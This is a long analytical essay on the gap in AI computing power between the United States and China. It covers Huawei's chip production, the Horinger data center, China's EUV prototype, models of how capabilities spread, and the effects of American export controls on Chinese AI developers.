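Huawei is relying on a part of chipmaking that Chinese companies have plenty of practice in. Chinese firms have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and the memory maker YMTC already uses a similar kind of bonding in its storage chips. China can also still import most of the machines needed for a two-layer stack. But Nvidia will reportedly stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, two years before Huawei does so in an AI chip, and with denser dies from TSMC.

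### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, provides evidence about the gap beyond production forecasts. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on its buildings and estimate how much power the machines inside could draw. They took moving fans and water vapor above the cooling towers as signs that a building was running. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

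They found about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips in operation at Horinger, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90 percent range 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

In August 2024, the largest site in the world was a Google data center with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The record has since doubled about every seven months. Huawei's Horinger site reached the 80,000 level two years after Google's, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will grow to only 141,000 by early 2028.

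A shortage of buildings or electricity probably doesn't explain the difference. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and 56 in the United States. These totals include data centers that aren't for AI, but the roughly twofold gap is much smaller than the 26-fold gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output.

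Horinger's capacity also depends on foreign know-how. Patel and colleagues say Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and one teardown of a 910C found TSMC logic dies and Korean memory. Huawei's next large sites will show more clearly what Chinese factories can do. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes plans for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. They would provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents, the same as Horinger today, and use half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

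Horinger is one site and can't represent all of China. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centers could match or slightly exceed it, and Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips at home and abroad. Their study is better evidence of what Huawei can build with its own chips than of how much compute a company such as Moonshot can get.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

EUV lithography is the hardest part of the supply chain to copy. ASML's machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, heating it to 200,000 degrees Celsius so that it emits EUV light. They focus this light onto the wafer with mirrors that take months to make. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML's supplier network includes 5,100 companies, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

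Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

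ASML took eighteen years to get from its first working prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips made with its machines, in 2019. If the Chinese team produces chips in 2030, it will have taken about five. The team knows that the technology works, and it can study ASML's results and salvage parts from older machines. But the two periods aren't quite comparable, because a first working chip is an easier goal than a machine that can run all day in a factory.

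Reuters' sources said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. China had been recruiting chip experts abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The Shenzhen team includes recently retired, Chinese-born engineers. Some recruits received identity cards with false names. Another recruit, Lin Nan, once led ASML's work on light sources. His group in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

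The laboratory is also trying to record skills that nobody has written down. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components of lithography machines while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed get bonuses.

Recruiting from ASML has worked less well for the optics, because ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss and its former employees don't have all the knowledge needed to make them. The know-how behind the machine is spread across thousands of companies, so hiring from one of them is not enough. Reuters' sources said the prototype lagged mainly because researchers had struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss. The prototype is also many times larger than ASML's machine, because the team failed to match its size and enlarged the design to get more power.

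News from 2026 suggests slow progress. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) described an EUV prototype that had not yet made any chips. In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it said contained 90 percent Chinese components. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put it three to five years from mass production. ASML's light sources reached about 250 watts before chipmakers began using them for mass production, and a dimmer source takes longer to expose each wafer.

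Experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. They suspect that China announces prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless, and partly because state-funded projects need to show results. However, those motives have little bearing on the Shenzhen machine, which China kept secret and Reuters learned about from people involved.

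Chinese toolmakers have made more progress on DUV. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, relays a report in The Information that a state-backed company in Shanghai has begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, which place water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. The first were due to reach SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker in 2026. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had predicted that China would produce such machines on a commercial scale around the mid-2030s.

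These deliveries don't yet refute the forecast, because the Chinese target is five machines a year and ASML makes about 130. Factories also have to find out whether the new machines are accurate and reliable enough. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China announced a DUV machine several years ago but that he hasn't heard of anyone using it in mass production.

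### Tacit knowledge in bombs and chip factories

Sociologists have studied this problem in nuclear weapons design, where governments also try to stop know-how from spreading. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used historical records and designers' recollections to argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing these weapons requires tacit knowledge as well as physics. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, part of that knowledge would disappear, and a later generation would have to reinvent it even with the old documents.

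According to an article in The Independent, physicists in the wartime Manhattan Project expected bomb design to be easy once they had enough plutonium or enriched uranium. The physicist Eugene Wigner therefore advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

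The need for tacit knowledge slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but several other countries still built them. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a new nuclear power also needs fissile material, processing plants and a great deal of money. Knowledge alone therefore can't explain the slow spread. It is similarly hard to tell how much a lack of know-how holds back chip production in China, because China lacks both the best machines and people experienced in using them.

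Chipmaking probably depends even more on practice than bomb design does. A few crude bombs that work are valuable to a country however expensive they were, but a chip factory achieves very little unless it can make working chips in volume. It has to repeat hundreds of steps on thousands of wafers a month, with few enough defects that most of the chips work.

TSMC's plant in Arizona shows how well a company can transfer this knowledge when it wants to. TSMC announced the plant in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, citing a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan. It began volume production of 4-nanometer chips in late 2024. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that about half of the plant's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan.

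In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that yields at TSMC's Arizona plant were about four percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan. Its source was Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American business and had an interest in presenting the plant as a success, and the figure came from early production. Still, it suggests that the know-how depends more on TSMC's people, equipment and routines than on anything special about Taiwan.

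TSMC needed more than four years to achieve this, even though it had every document, could order the same machines and had already mass-produced 4-nanometer chips at home. The Arizona plant also still relied on Taiwan to package the dies when it made its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2025. SMIC can hire some of TSMC's former engineers, but it can't bring over hundreds of colleagues who already work together, or call TSMC's head office when a machine malfunctions.

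### Could AI or state money shorten the learning?

Engineers already use AI in chip design. Google, for example, has used AlphaChip to arrange the parts of several generations of its TPU. Such tools could help Huawei get more computing out of each square millimeter, or design dies that still work with a few faults, although a better design doesn't reduce the number of defects on a wafer. They might also help with LogicFolding, since Epoch AI lists design software among the things that still have to improve before Huawei can reach its density target for 2031.

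AI could help with that too by finding patterns in a factory's measurements, but engineers would still have to test its suggestions on wafers and wait for the results. Suppose a factory starts with 0.4 defects per square centimeter and removes 10 percent of the remaining defects in each three-month round of experiments. It needs seven rounds, or 21 months, to reach 0.2. If AI makes each round as productive as two, the factory still needs four rounds, or a year. Factories can run several experiments at once, but those with the most wafers and the best measuring equipment will learn the most. AI may therefore help TSMC at least as much as SMIC.

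China's government has spent heavily on its chip industry. Patel and colleagues report that a state fund invested $2 billion in CXMT. They also put Huawei's spending on factory equipment at $7.3 billion in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, has raised $2.8 billion. The Changchun institute that worked on the Shenzhen prototype's optics advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates.

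CXMT is the best example of what money can achieve. According to Patel and colleagues, it is only a couple of years behind its foreign rivals in DDR5, the standard memory for new computers. They attribute this to its strong engineers, staff hired from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and American and Japanese toolmakers that taught it parts of the process. CXMT could buy modern machines and pay experienced people to show it how to use them, whereas the Shenzhen team has some experienced people but nobody will sell it an EUV machine or Zeiss's latest mirrors.

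A government that wants its own AI chips can also cover the cost of low yields. At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, each working die of the Ascend 950's size costs 2.2 times as much as it would without defects. A commercial manufacturer might lose its customers at that price. Packaging failures are harder to make up for, because each one can waste HBM as well as logic dies, and Huawei can't easily replace the HBM at any price. Epoch AI assumes that one in five of Huawei's earlier chips failed in packaging.

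## What each answer implies for controlling hardware

Governments contribute to Huawei's shortage of HBM by restricting what Korean memory makers and Dutch toolmakers can sell to China. They can also restrict finished chips, rented computing, the hiring of engineers and the use of AI models. The right control depends on where the lead comes from, because a ban on chip sales can't stop an employee from describing an algorithm to a rival, and Huawei can make more chips however good OpenAI's security is.

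### Matching controls to sources of a lead

| Source of the lead | Controls that bear on it | How fast the effect should fade |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic insights | Security of secrets | Within months, as rivals hear of a method or rediscover it |
| Data and training recipes | Security of secrets, limits on access to models | Within months, unless all the leading developers limit access |
| Engineering skill and hardware integration | Limits on hiring engineers and on renting large clusters | Over a year or two, once a rival runs large clusters of its own |
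| Access to chips | Limits on finished chips and rented computing | Over several years, as the rival's own production grows, or sooner through smuggling |
| Chip manufacturing | Limits on HBM, chipmaking tools, servicing and hiring engineers | Over a few years for HBM and perhaps a decade or more for EUV machines |

The periods in the last column are rough judgments based on past cases, such as DeepSeek's release of R1 four months after o1, xAI's two-year climb to near the frontier, and China's slow work on an EUV prototype.

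Some controls also take effect sooner than others. A limit on rented computing can take effect as soon as a contract ends. A ban on chip sales leaves a rival with the chips it already has, which stay useful for years, so the ban matters more as the leader installs newer ones. Restrictions on chipmaking tools are slower still, though a ban on servicing would work faster than a ban on new machines, because SMIC depends on DUV machines it already owns and has to keep running.

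Limits on the movement of engineers can hurt the country that imposes them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a count in which 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates. American companies that refused to hire such people would lose much of their talent, some of it to Chinese competitors.

Chip controls matter even if secrets are valuable. Take again a leader that has ten times the follower's compute and a secret method that makes its compute three times as effective, which gives it a thirtyfold advantage in effective compute. A control that halves the follower's chips raises the advantage to sixtyfold. If the secret then leaks, the advantage falls to twentyfold. The follower could learn the secret in one conversation, but to close the remaining gap it would have to manufacture chips, smuggle them or rent them abroad.

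### Why capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modeled what happens to a lead in compute as training gets cheaper. A developer's money buys a number of operations, and its algorithms turn those operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Over time, hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get more efficient. Pilz and colleagues report that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years. Together with better algorithms, this cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

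These improvements lower the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also let a given budget buy a better model, which helps the developers with the largest budgets too (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) described the same effects earlier for training data. In the version by Pilz and colleagues, a large company reaches a new capability first, a smaller company reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it, but by then the large company's models are far better.

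Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and a follower is limited to 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, the follower will reach the capability after ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the follower needs one year. The leader's efficiency improves just as much in the meantime. If the leader also quadruples its training compute every year, then when the follower reaches the capability after 2.1 years, the leader will have about 180 times the follower's effective compute, up from ten times today.

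The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long a hardware control can delay a follower. If the control divides the follower's compute by k, and the follower's efficiency grows by a factor of g a year, the follower reaches a given capability ln k / ln g years later than it would without the control.

| Growth in efficiency | Delay if the follower has half the compute | Delay if it has a tenth |
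|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 8 months | 25 months |
| 10 times a year | 4 months | 12 months |
| 60 times a year, the top of MIRI's range for catching up | 2 months | 7 months |

These delays hold only if a follower with fewer chips improves its methods as fast as before. Barnett's catalog suggests that much published research needs little hardware, but later tests at scale need a lot. If a tenfold cut in chips also slowed the follower's progress from threefold a year to twofold, it would need 3.3 years to make up the loss instead of 2.1.

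Pilz and colleagues also considered what would change their results. Leaders have raised their spending faster than other developers and increasingly keep their algorithms secret, which widens the gap. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. The gap narrows if a leader publishes its model's weights or a thief steals them, because others then get the capability without paying for the training. Extra compute also barely helps a leader once a task has little room for improvement. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s.

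### Capabilities with a ceiling and without one

Whether a performance gap closes can depend on the measure used. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer with a fixed budget to one whose spending grows exponentially, assuming both benefit from cheaper hardware and better methods. It calls a measure "meek" if the two developers' results eventually converge, and "mighty" if a gap remains.

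Any measure with an upper limit is meek. For example, an exam score can't exceed 100 percent, so the poorer developer's score eventually gets close to the richer one's. Under some mild conditions, a measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises by just 4 percent when compute goes from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

The same skill can look weak on one measure and strong on another. According to Fogelson and colleagues, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute, so a tenfold advantage in compute reduces errors by about 30 percent. The table applies that figure to a leader and a follower whose models carry out long jobs in many steps, where an error in any step makes the whole job fail.

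| | Follower | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single step, now | 99.0% | 99.3% | 0.3 points |
| Success on a single step, with a tenth of the errors | 99.90% | 99.93% | 0.03 points |
| Longest job with a 50% chance of success, now | 69 steps | 99 steps | 30 steps |
| Longest job with a 50% chance of success, with a tenth of the errors | 693 steps | 990 steps | 297 steps |

Customers who only need single steps will soon see no difference between the models, but those who want an agent to work alone for a week will see the gap grow. Similarly, a cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so extra compute no longer matters for beating people, but it may still help one program beat another.

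Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls only delay a rival in capabilities that have a ceiling, but can preserve a lasting gap in those that don't. Some dangerous uses have a ceiling, such as reliably helping someone reproduce a known software flaw or guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. The number of networks an attacker can break into at once has no ceiling. A chip control might therefore limit how much automated hacking a rival state could do, even if it failed to keep that state from acquiring the capability.

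The argument is about the long run, which could be many years away. At the rate above, cutting errors to a tenth takes about 3 million times as much effective compute. If efficiency tripled every year and training compute stayed constant, that would take more than 13 years. Fogelson and colleagues point out that even on meek measures, the gap grows before it shrinks. Secret algorithms would slow the follower further, but it would still catch up on these measures as long as some progress reached the whole field.

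### The American rules since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the United States blocked companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the change a landmark in relations between the two countries. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* later identified two weaknesses in the rule: officials had underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips, and they had relied too much on limiting the speed of the links between chips. A manufacturer could understate that speed or let customers adjust it after the sale. The H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 had slower links to comply with the rule. The rule was also meant to hold China's factories at 14 or 16 nanometers, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC.

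The Biden administration tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the 2024 package added 140 entities to the Entity List, which restricts the American technology a company can receive. The package also offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted similar controls.

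In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule extended the controls to the whole world. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) explains that the rule gave trusted allies easy access to chips, denied them to countries of concern and set quotas for everyone else. It also restricted exports of some models' weights. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In December, it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, this policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and is hard to enforce.

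In June 2026, the United States restricted access to finished models when it told Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. The models were available again on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

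Such a control can slow distillation, because a rival can't collect answers from a model it can't use. But it gives allies a reason to look for alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a frontier developer to negotiate guaranteed access and to keep open-weight models as a backup. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models, so sudden withdrawals of access could win them customers in allied countries.

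Rented computing was the largest remaining gap, because the rules on chip sales didn't clearly cover it, as IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), in 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but it stalled in the Senate, and the House has since passed a revised version.

Without waiting for the Senate, the Commerce Department's export control office, BIS (2026), announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in other countries, effective November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Data centers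 that already provide this computing have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The threshold for significant computing is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined peak speed. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) converts this to about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. A company using all of them could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about four months, but a training run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take more than 50 years.

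The threshold applies to each data center, or to a group of linked ones that operate as a single unit. A Chinese company could therefore stay below it by renting smaller clusters in separate places. That works for serving finished models but not for a large training run, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange data. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and serve them from abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

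### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported problems at two leading Chinese developers, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double if it loses all its overseas computing.

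The report mentions both chip rules and safeguards against distillation, but they have affected the companies at different times:

| | What has happened | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 is late, partly because safeguards made distillation harder | The rule on rented computing could delay it until early 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | Safeguards slowed its work | Without overseas computing, major releases could come a year or more apart instead of six months |

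The new rule can't explain much of the delay so far, because it had been in force for only a week and existing data centers have until February 17 to get a license. But some providers may have pulled back early. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Older chip restrictions may also have contributed, because GLM-5.5 is four times as large as Z.AI's existing model and needs more compute to train.

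Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's latest models because OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs harder to copy. A few companies can slow a follower with such safeguards, but they can't stop it while another good model remains available.

Moonshot has fewer alternatives to rented chips. Overseas Nvidia chips were crucial for developing Kimi K3, according to a report in The Information that KIberblick cites. Constantin reports that Moonshot is now looking for computing capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. If Moonshot's release interval does grow by six months, the best American models would gain about 7 more points on Epoch AI's index, at their usual pace, before Moonshot's next release.

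Comparing Z.AI and Moonshot in 2027 should be useful because Z.AI has partly switched on its own data center with Chinese chips, while Moonshot trains on rented chips abroad. If computing is the main constraint, Moonshot should fall further behind its old schedule than Z.AI. If both fall behind by about the same amount, the safeguards are a more likely cause.

Z.AI is also trying to get more from smaller models. In November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, it will support the view that restrictions push Chinese developers to become more efficient.

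Earlier controls let many chips through. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is equivalent to roughly a million H100s, more than Huawei's expected output for 2026. Many Chinese developers had more chips than the rules intended, so their past success is weak evidence that chips don't matter.

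### Lasting advantage or spur to competitors

Lennart Heim, who helped develop the 2023 model of diffusion, argued in a May 2025 RAND article that Chinese models were closing the gap but America's lasting advantage was its total computing capacity. Abiri, who cites the article, puts that advantage at about tenfold.

Total capacity matters because a developer needs chips for much more than training its best model. Suppose American developers have 10 million H100-equivalents and Chinese developers have 1 million, and each side uses 200,000 to train equally good models. The Americans have 9.8 million left for experiments, research agents and customers, and the Chinese have 800,000. The two models would score about the same on tests, even though the Americans could run about twelve times as many copies. Competition between American companies reduces this advantage, because they divide the chips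 among themselves and repeat some of each other's experiments.

Abiri, a law professor, thinks such leads don't last. He mainly argues that governments shouldn't drop safety rules to win a race, because a lead of a few months isn't worth it. In one popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, despite the American advantage in computing. He attributes this to falling costs, open publication, researchers changing jobs and adaptations to export controls.

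Gaps on this kind of ranking are a poor measure of total capacity, as Heim argued, so both could be right. The convergence didn't continue on Epoch AI's index, where the American lead grew again during 2025, when the training compute of leading Chinese open-weight models barely changed.

Abiri also argues that export controls strengthened the companies they were meant to hold back. He cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which the affected ones spent more on research and filed more patents. But he doesn't say whether these were Chinese buyers or American and allied sellers. If they were sellers, the study would weaken the argument that lost sales damage American research, but it wouldn't show that Chinese competitors grew stronger. Even if they were Chinese companies, more research spending and patents wouldn't show that they could make good chips in volume.

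Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made a similar argument against the controls, saying that they deprive American companies of a large market and push Chinese developers toward Huawei. Abiri reports that restrictions in 2025 cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. Chinese customers may also redesign their products to avoid American parts, which would make the loss permanent and leave American companies with less revenue for research.

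Supporters of the controls have a good reply for the next few years, because Huawei's output is limited by how much HBM it can get and how many working dies SMIC can make, not by demand. More Nvidia chips in China would therefore mostly add to Huawei's chips instead of replacing them. China will also probably fund its own chip industry whatever Nvidia sells, because it doesn't want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

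Nvidia's argument is stronger for software. DeepSeek's engineers now write programs for Ascend chips and publish them, which makes Huawei's platform more useful to everyone else. They would have less reason to do this if they could buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted. Restrictions on HBM and EUV machines can't prevent this work. Huawei will see limited benefits from it until Chinese factories can supply many more chips, but by then Nvidia might not be able to win those developers back.

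### Military uses that need little compute

Gupta and Reddie object to the controls for a different reason, criticizing the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on its training compute. Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Someone in China created a dataset called Zhousidun for training a model to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers, and such a model doesn't need a frontier training run either.

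Restrictions on H100s can't stop uses that require only a small model, such as targeting. A rule that could stop them would have to cover chips that factories and hobbyists buy every day. This is true whatever explains the frontier developers' lead, because a small targeting model doesn't require their secrets or their clusters.

Frontier chips still have military uses that the objection doesn't cover. A state that wants thousands of AI agents to search for software flaws, or to plan operations using huge amounts of intelligence data, needs a lot of computing power to run them. Controls on large clusters can slow a rival's work on these tasks even if they don't affect its drones.

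Gupta and Reddie also argue that compute thresholds are politically unstable. The government never defined which military uses it wanted to prevent, so companies and officials could bargain over the limits as a matter of trade. Events support this argument, since the United States approved H200 sales to selected Chinese customers for a share of the revenue within a year of issuing worldwide quotas. Gupta and Reddie would define weaponization by what a system can do and what its users intend, and would test systems on regularly updated benchmarks. This would measure danger better than counting chips does, but officials can count chips before a company trains a model and can test the finished model only when it is too late to prevent its training. They also can't test a model that a foreign developer keeps secret.

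### If a secret algorithm made small clusters sufficient

Hardware controls would be least useful if a new algorithm let a small cluster do the work of a huge one. At the new threshold of about 750 H100s, a company could perform 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. To train the equivalent of Grok 4 in that time, it would need an algorithm more than 200 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers made training about 350 times as efficient for a run of 10²² FLOP. That figure is an extrapolation, though, and the gain in their small models was only about eightfold.

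Ordinary progress could have the same effect more slowly. A 200-fold gain takes about five years if efficiency triples every year, and a little over two if it grows tenfold every year. To keep controlling today's capabilities, a government would have to keep lowering its threshold, and the rule would affect more and more ordinary businesses. Small clusters are also hard to find. A cluster of 750 H100s draws about a megawatt, so it would probably look like an ordinary data center in satellite images like those of Horinger.

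A sudden breakthrough would make secrecy more urgent than chip controls. If an American company made the discovery, one employee who leaked it could help a rival as much as having two hundred times as many chips would. Governments would have reason to treat the algorithm as a military secret, limit who could read the code and discourage publication. If a Chinese company made the discovery, American export controls could not stop that company from training a model that used it, and American developers would have to learn the method or find it themselves.

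Chips would still matter after such a discovery. Once the method spread, the developers with the largest clusters could use it to train much better models, unless the task had a ceiling or the method stopped working at scale. They could also run more copies of their models. But for capabilities that are dangerous above a fixed level, this advantage would provide little protection, because many small groups could reach that level.

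In that case, the time between when the leaders discover a dangerous capability and when it spreads would mainly be useful for preparing defenses. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers should test their models for such capabilities early, tell governments what they find, and use their better models to build defenses. For example, a company could use its best model to repair software before weaker models find the same flaws. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work as well in biology, where a stronger protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

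On the evidence so far, an algorithm that made small clusters sufficient looks possible but not likely. Barnett's catalog shows that researchers can discover important methods with very little hardware. But the largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured or estimated grow with compute, so developers with large clusters benefit most once the methods are widely known. Such an algorithm would have to deliver its gains at small scale, where most known improvements reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of two.
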